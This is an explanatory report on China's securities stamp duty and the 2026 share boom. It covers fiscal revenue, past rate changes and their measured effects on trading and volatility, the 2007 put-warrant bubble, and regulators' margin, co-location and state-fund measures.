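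Revenue in the general public budget rose 11.7% in July 2026 from a year earlier, the fastest monthly growth since late 2024. In *China's Fiscal Revenue Surges as State Spending Stagnates*, an analysis for the financial magazine Caixin, Cheng (2026) argues that tax receipts from the active stock market were masking sluggish government spending and a long property slump.

Officials described the year's figures more favourably. The Ministry of Finance attributed the good first-half revenue to the economy's resilience, rising prices, an active stock market and strong foreign trade, according to 南方都市报's *证券交易印花税翻番 个税重回第三大税种* (2026). Ren's *Tax data* (2026) reports that Hu Jinglin, the head of the tax administration, said tax data showed a stronger real economy and better profits.

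Part of this is well supported. Factory prices rose 2% over the first eight months, after a 41-month decline that ended in March. Yan Wei, a finance scholar at Renmin University, pointed out that taxes supplied about 90% of the growth in first-half revenue. In earlier years, governments relied more on fees, fines and other non-tax income. Another expert at the same seminar noted that tax revenue was still below its level in the first half of 2023.

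Higher stamp duty revenue is poor evidence of a stronger economy, though, because a share sale only moves an existing asset from one owner to another. The sale produces tax but adds almost nothing to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces. Huang used this to explain why tax revenue was growing slightly faster than GDP, but still concluded that the figures showed the economy's "resilience and vitality".

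Caixin's argument looks strongest for local governments, which do most of China's public spending. Their own revenue and spending both grew in the general public budget, but both fell if the fund budget, which includes land income, is counted as well. Amounts are for January to August 2026, in billions of yuan.

| Local governments | General public budget | Fund budget | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
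| Own revenue | 8,651.5 | 1,812.7 | 10,464.2 |
| Change from 2025 | +3.1% | −22.9% | −2.6% |
| Spending | 15,327.4 | 4,877.3 | 20,204.7 |
| Change from 2025 | +0.3% | −11.3% | −2.8% |

Local governments cover most of the gap between their revenue and spending with borrowing and transfers from the central government. The stamp duty made the national revenue figure look better while local budgets were shrinking, but it isn't included in the local revenue figures, so it didn't hide the decline there.

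Spending was weak overall, but it grew in some areas. Health spending across the country rose 9.2%, mainly because the government began paying more childcare subsidies, and spending on social security and employment rose 6.5%. Spending fell 12.3% on environmental protection, 6% on farming, forestry and water projects, and about 3% each on urban services and transport.

Wu Qiling, an analyst at GF Securities, suggested that falling land income and the effort to reduce local debt were holding back local spending. Wu expected spending to pick up after the Communist Party's Politburo called on 30 July for faster use of budget and bond money. It had not done so by the end of October, when local spending in the general public budget was up only 0.2% for the year to date and the loss of land income had grown to about 640 billion yuan.

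## Does a tax on trading restrain speculation?

A tax on share sales usually reduces trading, but it doesn't reliably make prices steadier. After China tripled its rate in May 2007, share trading dipped for a few weeks while speculators rushed to buy almost worthless securities that the tax did not cover. The 2026 duty of 0.05% is much lower than the 2007 rate, and it did not prevent a boom in which trading nearly doubled.

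### The argument for taxing trades

John Maynard Keynes called for a substantial tax on share dealing in 1936. *Taxing Financial Transactions* (Matheson, 2011) explains his worry that when people can sell at any moment, they stop estimating what a company will earn and try to guess what other investors will think of its shares. In 1978 the American economist James Tobin proposed a 1% tax on exchanging one currency for another. According to *Financial Transactions Taxes* (2020), he particularly wanted to deter short-term "round-trip excursions" into foreign currencies. Economists now use the name "Tobin tax" for taxes on share trading too.

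Joseph Stiglitz, and Lawrence and Victoria Summers, made the case for taxing share trades in 1989, because the cost falls most heavily on frequent traders. If each owner keeps a share for N years, the tax adds the rate divided by N to the yearly cost of owning it. Buyers then pay less for the share, because they and every later owner will have to bear that cost. Matheson estimates the effect for several rates, including 0.05%:

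| How long each owner keeps the share | Added cost per year (percentage points) | Fall in the share's value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.005 | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 0.05 | 1.6% |
| 3 months | 0.20 | 6.2% |
| About 5 weeks | 0.50 | 14.3% |

The estimates assume that investors require a yearly return 3 percentage points higher than the growth of dividends.

Summers and Summers expected the tax to discourage "noise traders", who act on market mood or recent price movements instead of information about a company. With fewer of them, prices should stay closer to what companies are worth. *One fundamental and two taxes* (Deng, Liu and Wei, 2018) cites a 1990 model in which volatility (how much prices move up and down) is proportional to the square of noise traders' share of the market. In that model, cutting their share from 60% to 50% would reduce volatility by about 31%.

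### The argument against

The tax also falls on people who trade because they have noticed a wrong price. Suppose a share is worth 20 yuan but sells for 19.90. An investor who buys it and resells it at 20 yuan makes 0.10 yuan before costs. At China's 1997 rate of 0.5% each for buyer and seller, the investor would pay about 0.20 yuan in tax on the two trades. The investor would therefore not buy the share, and its price would stay wrong for longer.

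A tax can also make a market less liquid. With fewer people ready to trade, each order moves the price further, so volatility could rise even if some speculators leave. The economists Frank Song and Junxi Zhang argued in 2005 that the effect on volatility depends on which traders the tax drives out.

Steadier prices can be less accurate. *Securities Transaction Taxes and Market Quality of Equity and Futures Markets* (Wang, 2014) separates price changes caused by new information from those caused by trading itself. A chipmaker's share price should fall quickly when the company loses a big customer. A tax that slowed this fall would reduce measured volatility but leave the price too high for longer.

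Evidence from other countries partly supports the critics. *The Impact of Transaction Tax on Stock Markets* (Zhang, 2019) summarises research by Steven Umlauf, which found that 60% of trading in the 11 most active Swedish share classes moved to London after Sweden raised its tax to 2% in 1986. Volatility was highest while the 2% rate applied. Deng and colleagues report that France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of large companies' shares in 2012, and that several studies found it reduced trading but did not significantly change volatility.

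### China's rate changes

China has changed its stamp duty rate eight times since October 1991, when it began charging buyers and sellers 0.3% each in both Shanghai and Shenzhen. The trading figures below come from *The impact of the securities transaction tax on the Chinese stock market* (Su and Zheng, 2010), which compares average trading in the 10 trading days before and after each change up to April 2008.

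| Date of change | Buyer pays | Seller pays | Change in Shanghai trading | Share prices after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 0.5% | 0.5% | −25% | — |
| June 1998 | 0.4% | 0.4% | −19% | — |
| November 2001 | 0.2% | 0.2% | +77% | — |
| January 2005 | 0.1% | 0.1% | +36% | — |
| 30 May 2007 | 0.3% | 0.3% | −9% | Shanghai index fell 6.15% that day |
| 24 April 2008 | 0.1% | 0.1% | +120% | Shanghai index rose more than 9% |
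| 19 September 2008 | None | 0.1% | — | Similar rise |
| 28 August 2023 | None | 0.05% | Brief jump at the opening | Main indexes rose |

The price reactions to the cuts come from Yicai Global's *Chinese Stock Indexes Gain After Country Halves Stamp Duty on Trading*.

Some of the effects on trading faded quickly. The next table extends the comparison for three of the changes, again using Su and Zheng's Shanghai figures.

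| Change | 10 days before and after | 40 days | 75 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase of May 1997 | −25% | −35% | −31% |
| Increase of May 2007 | −9% | −21% | +10% |
| Cut of April 2008 | +120% | +8% | −25% |

In 2007, only the 40-day fall was large enough to stand out from the market's normal variation. After the 2008 stamp duty cut, trading more than doubled at first but fell below its earlier level within four months.

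These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the tax, because the government chose when to change it. A senior securities official told Deng and colleagues that the Ministry of Finance sometimes agreed to a cut when the share index was low. The researchers also found that the government tended to raise the rate if the market had risen in the previous month and cut it if the market had fallen. The market would probably have been volatile around those dates even if the rate had stayed the same, which may be why Su and Zheng found that volatility generally rose after both increases and cuts.

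### The 1997 increase

The government announced the 1997 increase after the market closed on Friday 9 May, and it applied from the following Monday. Badi Baltagi, Dong Li and Qi Li found in a 2006 study that trading volume fell by about a third. The rate had risen by two-thirds, so if share prices did not change, revenue would have grown much less than the rate:

1.67 × 0.67 = 1.11, or an increase of about 11%

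Matheson converts the result into an elasticity, the percentage change in trading for each 1% change in cost. The elasticity was about −0.5 for the tax alone and −1 for total trading costs, including brokers' commission.

Baltagi and colleagues also found that volatility rose and that prices adjusted more slowly to new information. Zhang studied the same tax increase, comparing equal periods of 15 to 75 trading days before and after it. Volatility was higher afterwards on both exchanges, although the evidence was weaker for Shanghai than for Shenzhen. Neither study compared these shares with similar ones whose tax was unchanged, so the finding that trading fell is more convincing than the claim that the tax made prices less stable.

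### The 2007 increase and the warrant bubble

At midnight on 30 May 2007, the government announced that it was tripling the duty from 0.1% to 0.3% for both buyer and seller to cool an overheated share market. The higher rate took effect when trading opened that morning. The duty did not apply to warrants, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, called the strike price.

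A put warrant gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. If the strike price is 5 yuan and the share falls to 3 yuan, the owner can buy a share in the market, sell it for 5 yuan under the warrant, and gain 2 yuan. If the share trades at 20 yuan when the warrant expires, the warrant is worthless, because the owner could get more by selling the share in the market. The warrant can never pay more than 5 yuan, even if the share becomes worthless.

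By mid-2007, share prices had risen so far that the five put warrants then trading had almost no chance of paying anything, but people still traded them. *The Chinese Warrants Bubble* (Xiong and Yu, 2009) found that more than a dozen Chinese put warrants between 2005 and 2008 became certain to expire worthless, yet each changed hands nearly three times a day at inflated prices. Some sold for more than their strike price, which no reasonable estimate of their value could justify.

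The tax increase made this much worse. On 30 May, trading in the put warrants jumped to about 12 times its previous level and their prices rose by an average of 57.6%, according to *Feedback Trading and the Chinese Put Warrants Bubble* (Pearson, Yang and Zhang, 2022). The Hualing warrant rose from 1.16 to 1.49 yuan while its trading increased 19-fold.

In *The Whack-a-Mole Game*, Cai, He and colleagues used account records to see who was buying. Their sample included nearly 13 million investor accounts at the Shenzhen exchange. The figures below come from CUHK Business School's summary of the research, *Did a Stamp Duty Hike in China’s Stock Market Turn into Whack-A-Mole*.

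| | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Average warrant trades per account | 0.23 | 1.49 |
| Average put warrant trades per account | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| Trading in the five put warrants (billion yuan) | 28.3 | 1,086 |

New investors began trading warrants, and existing holders traded them more. To check whether the fall in share prices alone could have attracted the newcomers, Cai and colleagues examined five dates away from the tax increase. An average of about 5,200 people bought put warrants for the first time on those days, far fewer than after the increase.

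Avoiding the tax was probably not the only motive. At the time, investors could not bet against shares by borrowing and selling them, so put warrants were the only product that was supposed to gain when shares fell. Pearson and colleagues suggest that this drew attention to them on a day when the Shanghai index lost 6.15%. Cai and colleagues doubt that investors were seriously trying to protect themselves, because the warrants were so far from paying out that they offered almost no protection.

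Pearson and colleagues found, using trading records from a large broker, that people who had made money on warrants were likely to buy them again. The gains of 30 May therefore led to more buying, which pushed prices up further. Xiong and Yu favour another explanation, in which people overpaid because they hoped to resell to someone even more optimistic. Under either explanation, the tax increase could have started the bubble even though something else kept it going.

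Some financial institutions had permission to create new warrants, and they made 20 billion yuan by selling overpriced put warrants, according to Powers and Xiao (2014). The government closed the warrant market in 2008.

The higher duty slowed the rise in share prices for about a month. Prices then climbed to a record in October 2007.

### Companies listed in both mainland China and Hong Kong

Deng and colleagues used a better comparison group, the Hong Kong shares of 53 companies that also traded in mainland China. Both kinds of share gave owners the same dividends and votes, but the mainland tax changes applied only to the mainland shares. Controls on moving money across the border largely prevented investors from switching between the markets. Bad news about a company should affect both of its shares, so a change in the mainland share's volatility relative to that of the Hong Kong share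 is more likely to come from the tax.

The study compared the 240 trading days before and after each of the seven tax changes between 1997 and 2008. On average, mainland volatility was about 22% lower when the tax was higher, and the turnover rate was 55% lower. Prices were also harder to predict from past movements, which suggests that they reflected information better. This is the strongest evidence in favour of the tax, but it comes from large changes, which averaged about 0.3 percentage points for buyer and seller combined.

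The five rate changes from 1997 to 2007 fit the argument for the tax, but around both 2008 cuts, a higher rate went with higher volatility. Deng and colleagues think this is because professional investors had become more important. Similarly, they found that across companies, a higher tax went with steadier prices for shares that institutions seldom traded and less steady prices for shares they traded heavily. The effect changed direction at about 20 institutional investors per company, though Deng and colleagues warn against relying on the exact number.

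The evidence from 2008 is weaker than the average result. The two cuts came less than five months apart, so the periods studied around them overlap, and both came during the global financial crisis. Hong Kong was more open to foreign investors, so the crisis may have made share prices more volatile there than on the mainland. Mainland shares would then look less volatile than those in Hong Kong after the cuts, even if the tax had no effect.

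Wang and Li (2012), in *Impact of the Securities Transaction Tax on Stock Markets*, also used companies listed in both places. They found strong evidence that the tax reduces trading but mixed results for volatility.

### The 2023 cut

Halving the duty in August 2023 had little visible effect on trading beyond the first day. *Stamping it out*, Gupta's analysis for the market-data company BMLL, compares trading on 28 August, the day the cut took effect, with the July average. In the first hour, the value of trading doubled for the 10 most easily traded shares in a leading Shenzhen index and nearly quadrupled for the 10 least easily traded. Trading was back to normal by the end of the day. The gap between buying and selling prices hardly changed.

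One day is a short test, and because the market was weak at the time, the cut may have prevented a larger decline in trading. But a small effect is plausible because the 2023 cut reduced the tax on buying and then selling a share by only 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points in April 2008.

### What could 0.05% do in 2026?

Whether the stamp duty deters a trade depends on the gain the trader expects. The duty on a 20-yuan share is 0.01 yuan, which is tiny compared with the price swings in AI shares in 2026, but the expected gain can be much smaller than the possible movement in price.

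Suppose a share will either rise or fall by 3% the next day. A trader who thinks the chance of a rise is 51% expects to gain:

(51% × 3%) − (49% × 3%) = 0.06%

The 0.05% duty would take most of a very small expected gain, but only one-twelfth of the gain for a trader who is 60% sure of a rise and expects to make 0.6%. The tax therefore discourages people with a small, carefully measured advantage more than people who are confident that AI shares will keep rising. Quantitative funds that seek many small gains are more likely to notice it than someone buying a chipmaker's shares after a week of large rises.

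A higher rate would have more effect. If a broker charges 0.025% on each purchase and sale, returning the duty to 0.1% would raise the cost of buying and selling 100,000 yuan of shares by 44%, from about 113 yuan to 163, including the small exchange and clearing fees. The next table uses two estimates of how strongly Chinese investors respond to trading costs: −1, from the 1997 study, and −0.55, which Su and Zheng calculated from several increases.

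| Elasticity | Change in trading | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | −18% | +63% |
| −1 | −31% | +39% |

These estimates may be too high, because the increases of 1997 and 2007 were eight times as large in percentage points. Even the larger estimated fall in trading would be smaller than the 40% drop in daily trading between July and October 2026, when the rate did not change.

The effect on volatility is harder to predict. Individuals still do most of the trading, as they did when higher taxes seemed to calm the market. But many large AI companies probably have far more than 20 institutional investors, and Deng and colleagues found that a higher tax went with larger price swings in the shares of such companies.

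### Where trading could move

ETFs are the most obvious way to avoid a higher duty, and investors were already putting large sums into them in the summer of 2026. Trading in ETFs would be less likely to produce a bubble like the one in 2007, because the funds own shares. If a fund's units became much more expensive than those shares, large traders could profit by exchanging shares for new units and selling the units.

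The duty also does not apply to futures and options on share indexes. They let investors make large bets with a small deposit, so a move into them could increase risk even as share trading fell. Convertible bonds, which their owners can exchange for a company's shares, are another untaxed alternative.

Traders trying to avoid the mainland duty would have less reason to move to Hong Kong than traders in Swedish shares had to move to London, because Hong Kong charges a total of 0.2% on a purchase and a sale. The mainland duty would be half that even if it were doubled to 0.1%.

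## What did Chinese regulators do about the boom?

The government kept the stamp duty on share sales at 0.05% throughout the 2026 boom and the slump that followed. To cool the market in January, regulators limited new borrowing and moved fast traders' servers out of exchange data centres, while state-backed funds sold heavily. After share prices fell, the exchanges reversed the borrowing limit and the state funds went back to supporting the market.

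Tax receipts show that the government did not return to the old rate. In October, the duty raised less than half of what it would have raised at 0.1%, based on the trading reported by 中财网. Support measures announced on 22 November cut several exchange fees but did not change the duty, according to Xinhua's *China announces measures to steady stock market* (2026).

### The January record and the limit on borrowing

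A-share trading reached 3.7 trillion yuan on Tuesday 13 January, according to China Daily. The next day it reached 3.99 trillion, a record at the time and about three and a half times the five-year average, according to Fintool's *China Pulls the Brakes* (2026). The stamp duty on that day's sales came to about 2 billion yuan.

Investors had borrowed more than 2.6 trillion yuan from brokers by then, also a record. Some brokers were close to their lending limit, which the rules set at three times a firm's net capital, according to 环球网's *两融余额站上2.6万亿,券商额度告急监管出手降温* (2026).

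On 14 January the three mainland exchanges raised the minimum margin ratio from 80% to 100%, with the approval of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). The ratio is the investor's deposit divided by the loan, so raising it reduces how much an investor can borrow with the same deposit. The exchanges wanted to reduce borrowing when margin trading was active and money was plentiful, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing Stock Exchanges Raise Minimum Margin Requirement* (2026).

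From 19 January, an investor with a deposit of 1 million yuan could borrow at most 1 million, down from 1.25 million (1 million ÷ 0.80). Amounts below are in yuan, and the last three rows assume the investor borrows the maximum.

| | At 80% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Largest loan | 1,250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Shares the investor can buy | 2,250,000 | 2,000,000 |
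| Loss if the shares fall 10% | 225,000 | 200,000 |
| Duty on selling at the purchase price | 1,125 | 1,000 |

The rule cut the largest possible loan by a fifth but total buying power by only 11%. It applied only to new loans, and existing loans kept their old terms even when renewed, so it did not force anyone to sell.

The CSI 300 had been up 1.2% during the day but fell 0.4% after the announcement. By 16 January the Shanghai Composite had dropped 2.1% from its peak two days earlier, according to Asia Times (2026). But the pause did not last, and average daily trading reached 3.20 trillion yuan in May. The margin balance climbed to 3.03 trillion yuan by 1 July. Borrowing might have grown faster without the rule, but investors who were borrowing less than the maximum had little reason to change.

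The exchanges had last changed the ratio in August 2023, when they lowered it from 100% to 80% to help a weak market. The government also halved the stamp duty that month. In January 2026 the exchanges raised the ratio back to 100%, but the government left the stamp duty at the halved rate.

The margin rule had practical advantages over a higher duty. It affects only people who borrow, while a higher duty would fall on every seller. The exchanges can change the rule with the CSRC's approval, whereas the Ministry of Finance and the tax administration made the 2023 duty cut. The 2007 duty increase had also sent speculators into untaxed warrants.

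### Moving the fast traders' servers

High-frequency traders use computers that react to price changes in thousandths or millionths of a second. At that speed the length of the cable matters, so traders placed their servers in the exchanges' data centres. In January the CSRC asked brokers to remove servers dedicated to individual clients, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in Reuters' *China curbs ‘flash boys’ access to exchange data, sources say* (2026).

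The Shanghai Futures Exchange gave its fastest clients until the end of February to move their servers out and other clients until 30 April, Asia Times reported. In July a committee of China's fund industry association confirmed to Yicai (第一财经) that exchanges had told brokers to move clients' servers out. Brokers also had to withdraw private gateways reserved for single clients.

Moving high-frequency trading servers out of the exchanges' data centres did not by itself remove their speed advantage. Futures brokers rushed to rent space in nearby data centres and expected little disruption, according to *Brokers must shift HFT servers after China colocation ban*.

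The exchanges then planned to close the local network lines inside their data centres on the evening of 31 July, and a technical document sent to brokers required a round-trip delay of at least 2 milliseconds on every outside line, 金融界 reported. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a server across the street would have no speed advantage over one roughly 200 kilometres away.

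These steps make competition among fast traders more equal. They do much less for someone placing orders by hand, who needs far longer than 2 milliseconds to read a price. They also have a limited effect on the typical private quantitative fund. A fund that replaces its holdings 40 times a year keeps each share for about six trading days, so its profit depends mainly on choosing the right shares. Quantitative funds that mainly buy shares grew by 1.1 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, to 1.83 trillion, despite the loss of the servers.

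Exchanges also classify an account as high-frequency if it places and cancels at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day, and they treat unusually rapid ordering and cancelling as abnormal trading. The committee said most quantitative traders stayed well below 300 orders a second.

### State funds on both sides of the market

China's "national team" is a group of state-backed investors that usually buys shares when the market falls. Its best-known member is Central Huijin, a state investment company. The team mostly trades ETFs, which allow it to influence hundreds of share prices with a few orders.

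The national team sold at least $123 billion of ETFs in January 2026, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate reported by The Edge Singapore. It sold to restrain speculation in AI-linked shares, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by investingLive (2026). Yicai's *Net Outlow From Broad-Based China ETFs Hits Over USD100 Billion* reports that investors withdrew a net 738.2 billion yuan from broad ETFs between 1 and 26 January, and that Central Huijin sharply cut its holdings in nine of the largest.

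These withdrawals were a much larger intervention than a small change in the duty would have been. When investors withdraw money from an ETF, the underlying shares are usually sold. If all 738.2 billion yuan withdrawn led to share sales, the duty on those sales was about 0.37 billion yuan.

The "national team" appeared to be buying again by 23 March, when the Shanghai Composite fell 3.6% and trading jumped in the ETFs the team favours, according to Caixin's *China's 'National Team' Steps In as Stocks Fall* (2026). That was three months before the market peaked, so the government seems to have already been supporting prices during the boom.

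Regulators did not use new listings to slow the market in the same way. In January officials were planning more technology listings, according to MNI's *China Eyes More Tech IPOs, State Funds To Curb Volatility*. CXMT's record listing went ahead in July while technology shares were falling, and the Shanghai exchange accepted YMTC's listing application a month later. New shares can cool a rally by giving investors more to buy, but in a falling market they compete with existing shares for investors' money.

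### Support after the fall

In July the central bank, Central Huijin and three other state financial companies acted together to steady the market, according to 东方财富网. Larger sums followed between early October and late November, when investors put a net 800 billion yuan or slightly less into share ETFs, according to Xinhua's *China sends key signals to steady capital market* (2026). That is slightly more than they had withdrawn from broad ETFs in January, although neither total consists only of state money. Listed companies and their shareholders bought nearly 60 billion yuan of the companies' shares over the same period.

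The central bank also made borrowing for share buybacks cheaper in November, and it ran a third round of a facility that helps brokers, funds and insurers raise money to buy shares. On 27 November the State Council called for Central Huijin to play a stronger role as something close to a market stabilisation fund.

The exchanges lowered the margin ratio back to 80% on 30 November. Brokers may apply the lower ratio to existing loans as well as new ones, according to Global Times' *China cuts margin requirements for A shares* (2026). The loosening was broader than January's tightening, which had not applied to existing loans.

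Estimates put the extra borrowing capacity at nearly 400 billion yuan. About 100 billion would come from investors' unused deposits and 300 billion from easier terms on existing loans, according to Global Times' *China cuts minimum stock margin requirement to 80%* (2026). These figures are upper limits, because investors do not have to borrow more and had been repaying loans for months. The full 400 billion would equal a quarter of an average day's trading in October.

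### Was Beijing right to cool the market?

Some analysts think the government is too cautious. In July, Chinese investors rushed into funds that can buy foreign shares within official limits, and Wu (2026) describes the concern that caution at home was sending this money to Wall Street. Xiao Geng, a public policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, told Wu that regulators should move beyond "pure risk prevention" and help people build and keep wealth.

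The same analysts argue for "good bubbles" that promote growth. High share prices let companies raise money cheaply, and they keep it even if their shares later fall. CXMT, for example, still has the 66.6 billion yuan it raised. But investors who bought its shares at their peak price helped pay for that growth with their losses, and companies that never become profitable can also raise money when share prices are high.

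The claim about Wall Street is harder to support. Chinese technology shares and A-share trading rose strongly for months after the January measures, so caution did not keep investors away then. By July, US indexes were at record highs and Chinese technology shares were falling, which gave investors a reason to buy abroad regardless of Beijing's policy.

The main argument for cooling the market is that when prices fall, forced sales by investors who borrowed to buy shares push them down further. Regulators wanted to prevent another heavily leveraged boom, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Margin Trading Rules to Cool Stock Market Rally* (2026). A manager of margin lending at a listed broker told 环球网 that the aim was to avoid a repeat of 2015, when a boom built on borrowing ended in a crash.

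The January rule reduced that danger only slightly. In the example above, a 10% fall costs the investor 22.5% of their deposit under the old limit and 20% under the new one. The rule would have had a larger effect if it had covered existing loans, but it might then have caused the forced selling it was meant to prevent.

A third view is that the rules should not be changed in either direction. 第一财经 warned in a 23 November editorial against using trading rules as policy tools and suggested leaving margin ratios more to the market. It argued that a lower ratio may do nothing for careful investors who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere, and may encourage people who underestimate the risk. Zhang Jun, chief economist at China Galaxy Securities, also wanted lasting arrangements instead of emergency rescues. He wrote in 新京报 that stability should mean stopping a short-term panic from becoming a downward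 spiral, and that it did not require share prices to keep rising.

### Proposals to change the rules or the tax

Much of the public pressure in 2026 was about quantitative funds. In July the commentator Pi Haizhou, writing in 中财网, called for a limit of 15 orders a second, which he presented as US practice, and for a temporary ban on quantitative trading while the government was supporting the market. In September he suggested that regulators might abolish quantitative trading, 金融界 reported. He also wanted small investors to receive more of the shares in new listings.

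The fund association's committee said that neither the US securities regulator nor US exchanges had a limit of 15 orders a second, and that some US firms place and cancel more than 10,000 a second. It also denied that quantitative funds had caused July's falls, saying that many had bought more than they sold on the worst days. Its evidence is not independent, because it came from large brokers and the funds themselves.

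The economist Lian Ping instead proposed letting individual investors sell shares on the day they buy them, to offset the advantages of quantitative funds. This would probably increase stamp duty revenue, because a small investor could sell the same holding several times a day. It would also make it easier to lose money through frequent trading.

A higher stamp duty for quantitative funds would slow them by raising their costs. At a rate of 0.1%, a fund that replaces its holdings 40 times a year would pay 4% of its portfolio in duty instead of 2%. Based on CITIC's estimates, private quantitative funds would pay about 30 billion yuan more a year if they traded as much as before, though they would probably trade less.

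The government could probably raise the duty to 0.1% for these funds by withdrawing the 2023 relief from them alone. A higher rate would require a change in the law. Officials would also have to decide who counts as a quantitative trader.

Cutting the duty is the traditional way to support a falling market, but little of it is left to cut. Abolishing it would save investors only as much as the 2023 cut did, and that cut had little visible effect on trading. Abolition would also cost the central government about 3% of its general budget revenue, judging by the first eight months of 2026.

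### Revenue and household wealth

The government collects more stamp duty when trading is heavy, but it also has reasons to fear a crash. Analysts quoted by Xinhua said the share market affects household assets and income as well as company finance. The property slump has already reduced the value of people's homes, and officials want households to feel wealthier.

Individual investors' possible losses are far larger than the tax. Bloomberg estimated that mainland shares had lost $2.4 trillion in value by October. If individuals owned 30–39% of the market and their shares fell as much as the average, they lost about 5–6 trillion yuan. The duty will probably raise less than 0.3 trillion yuan in all of 2026.

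The government's decision to keep the rate at 0.05% also fits better with worry about triggering a fall in share prices than with a wish for revenue. Returning the rate to 0.1% would probably have raised more money, even if investors had traded less.
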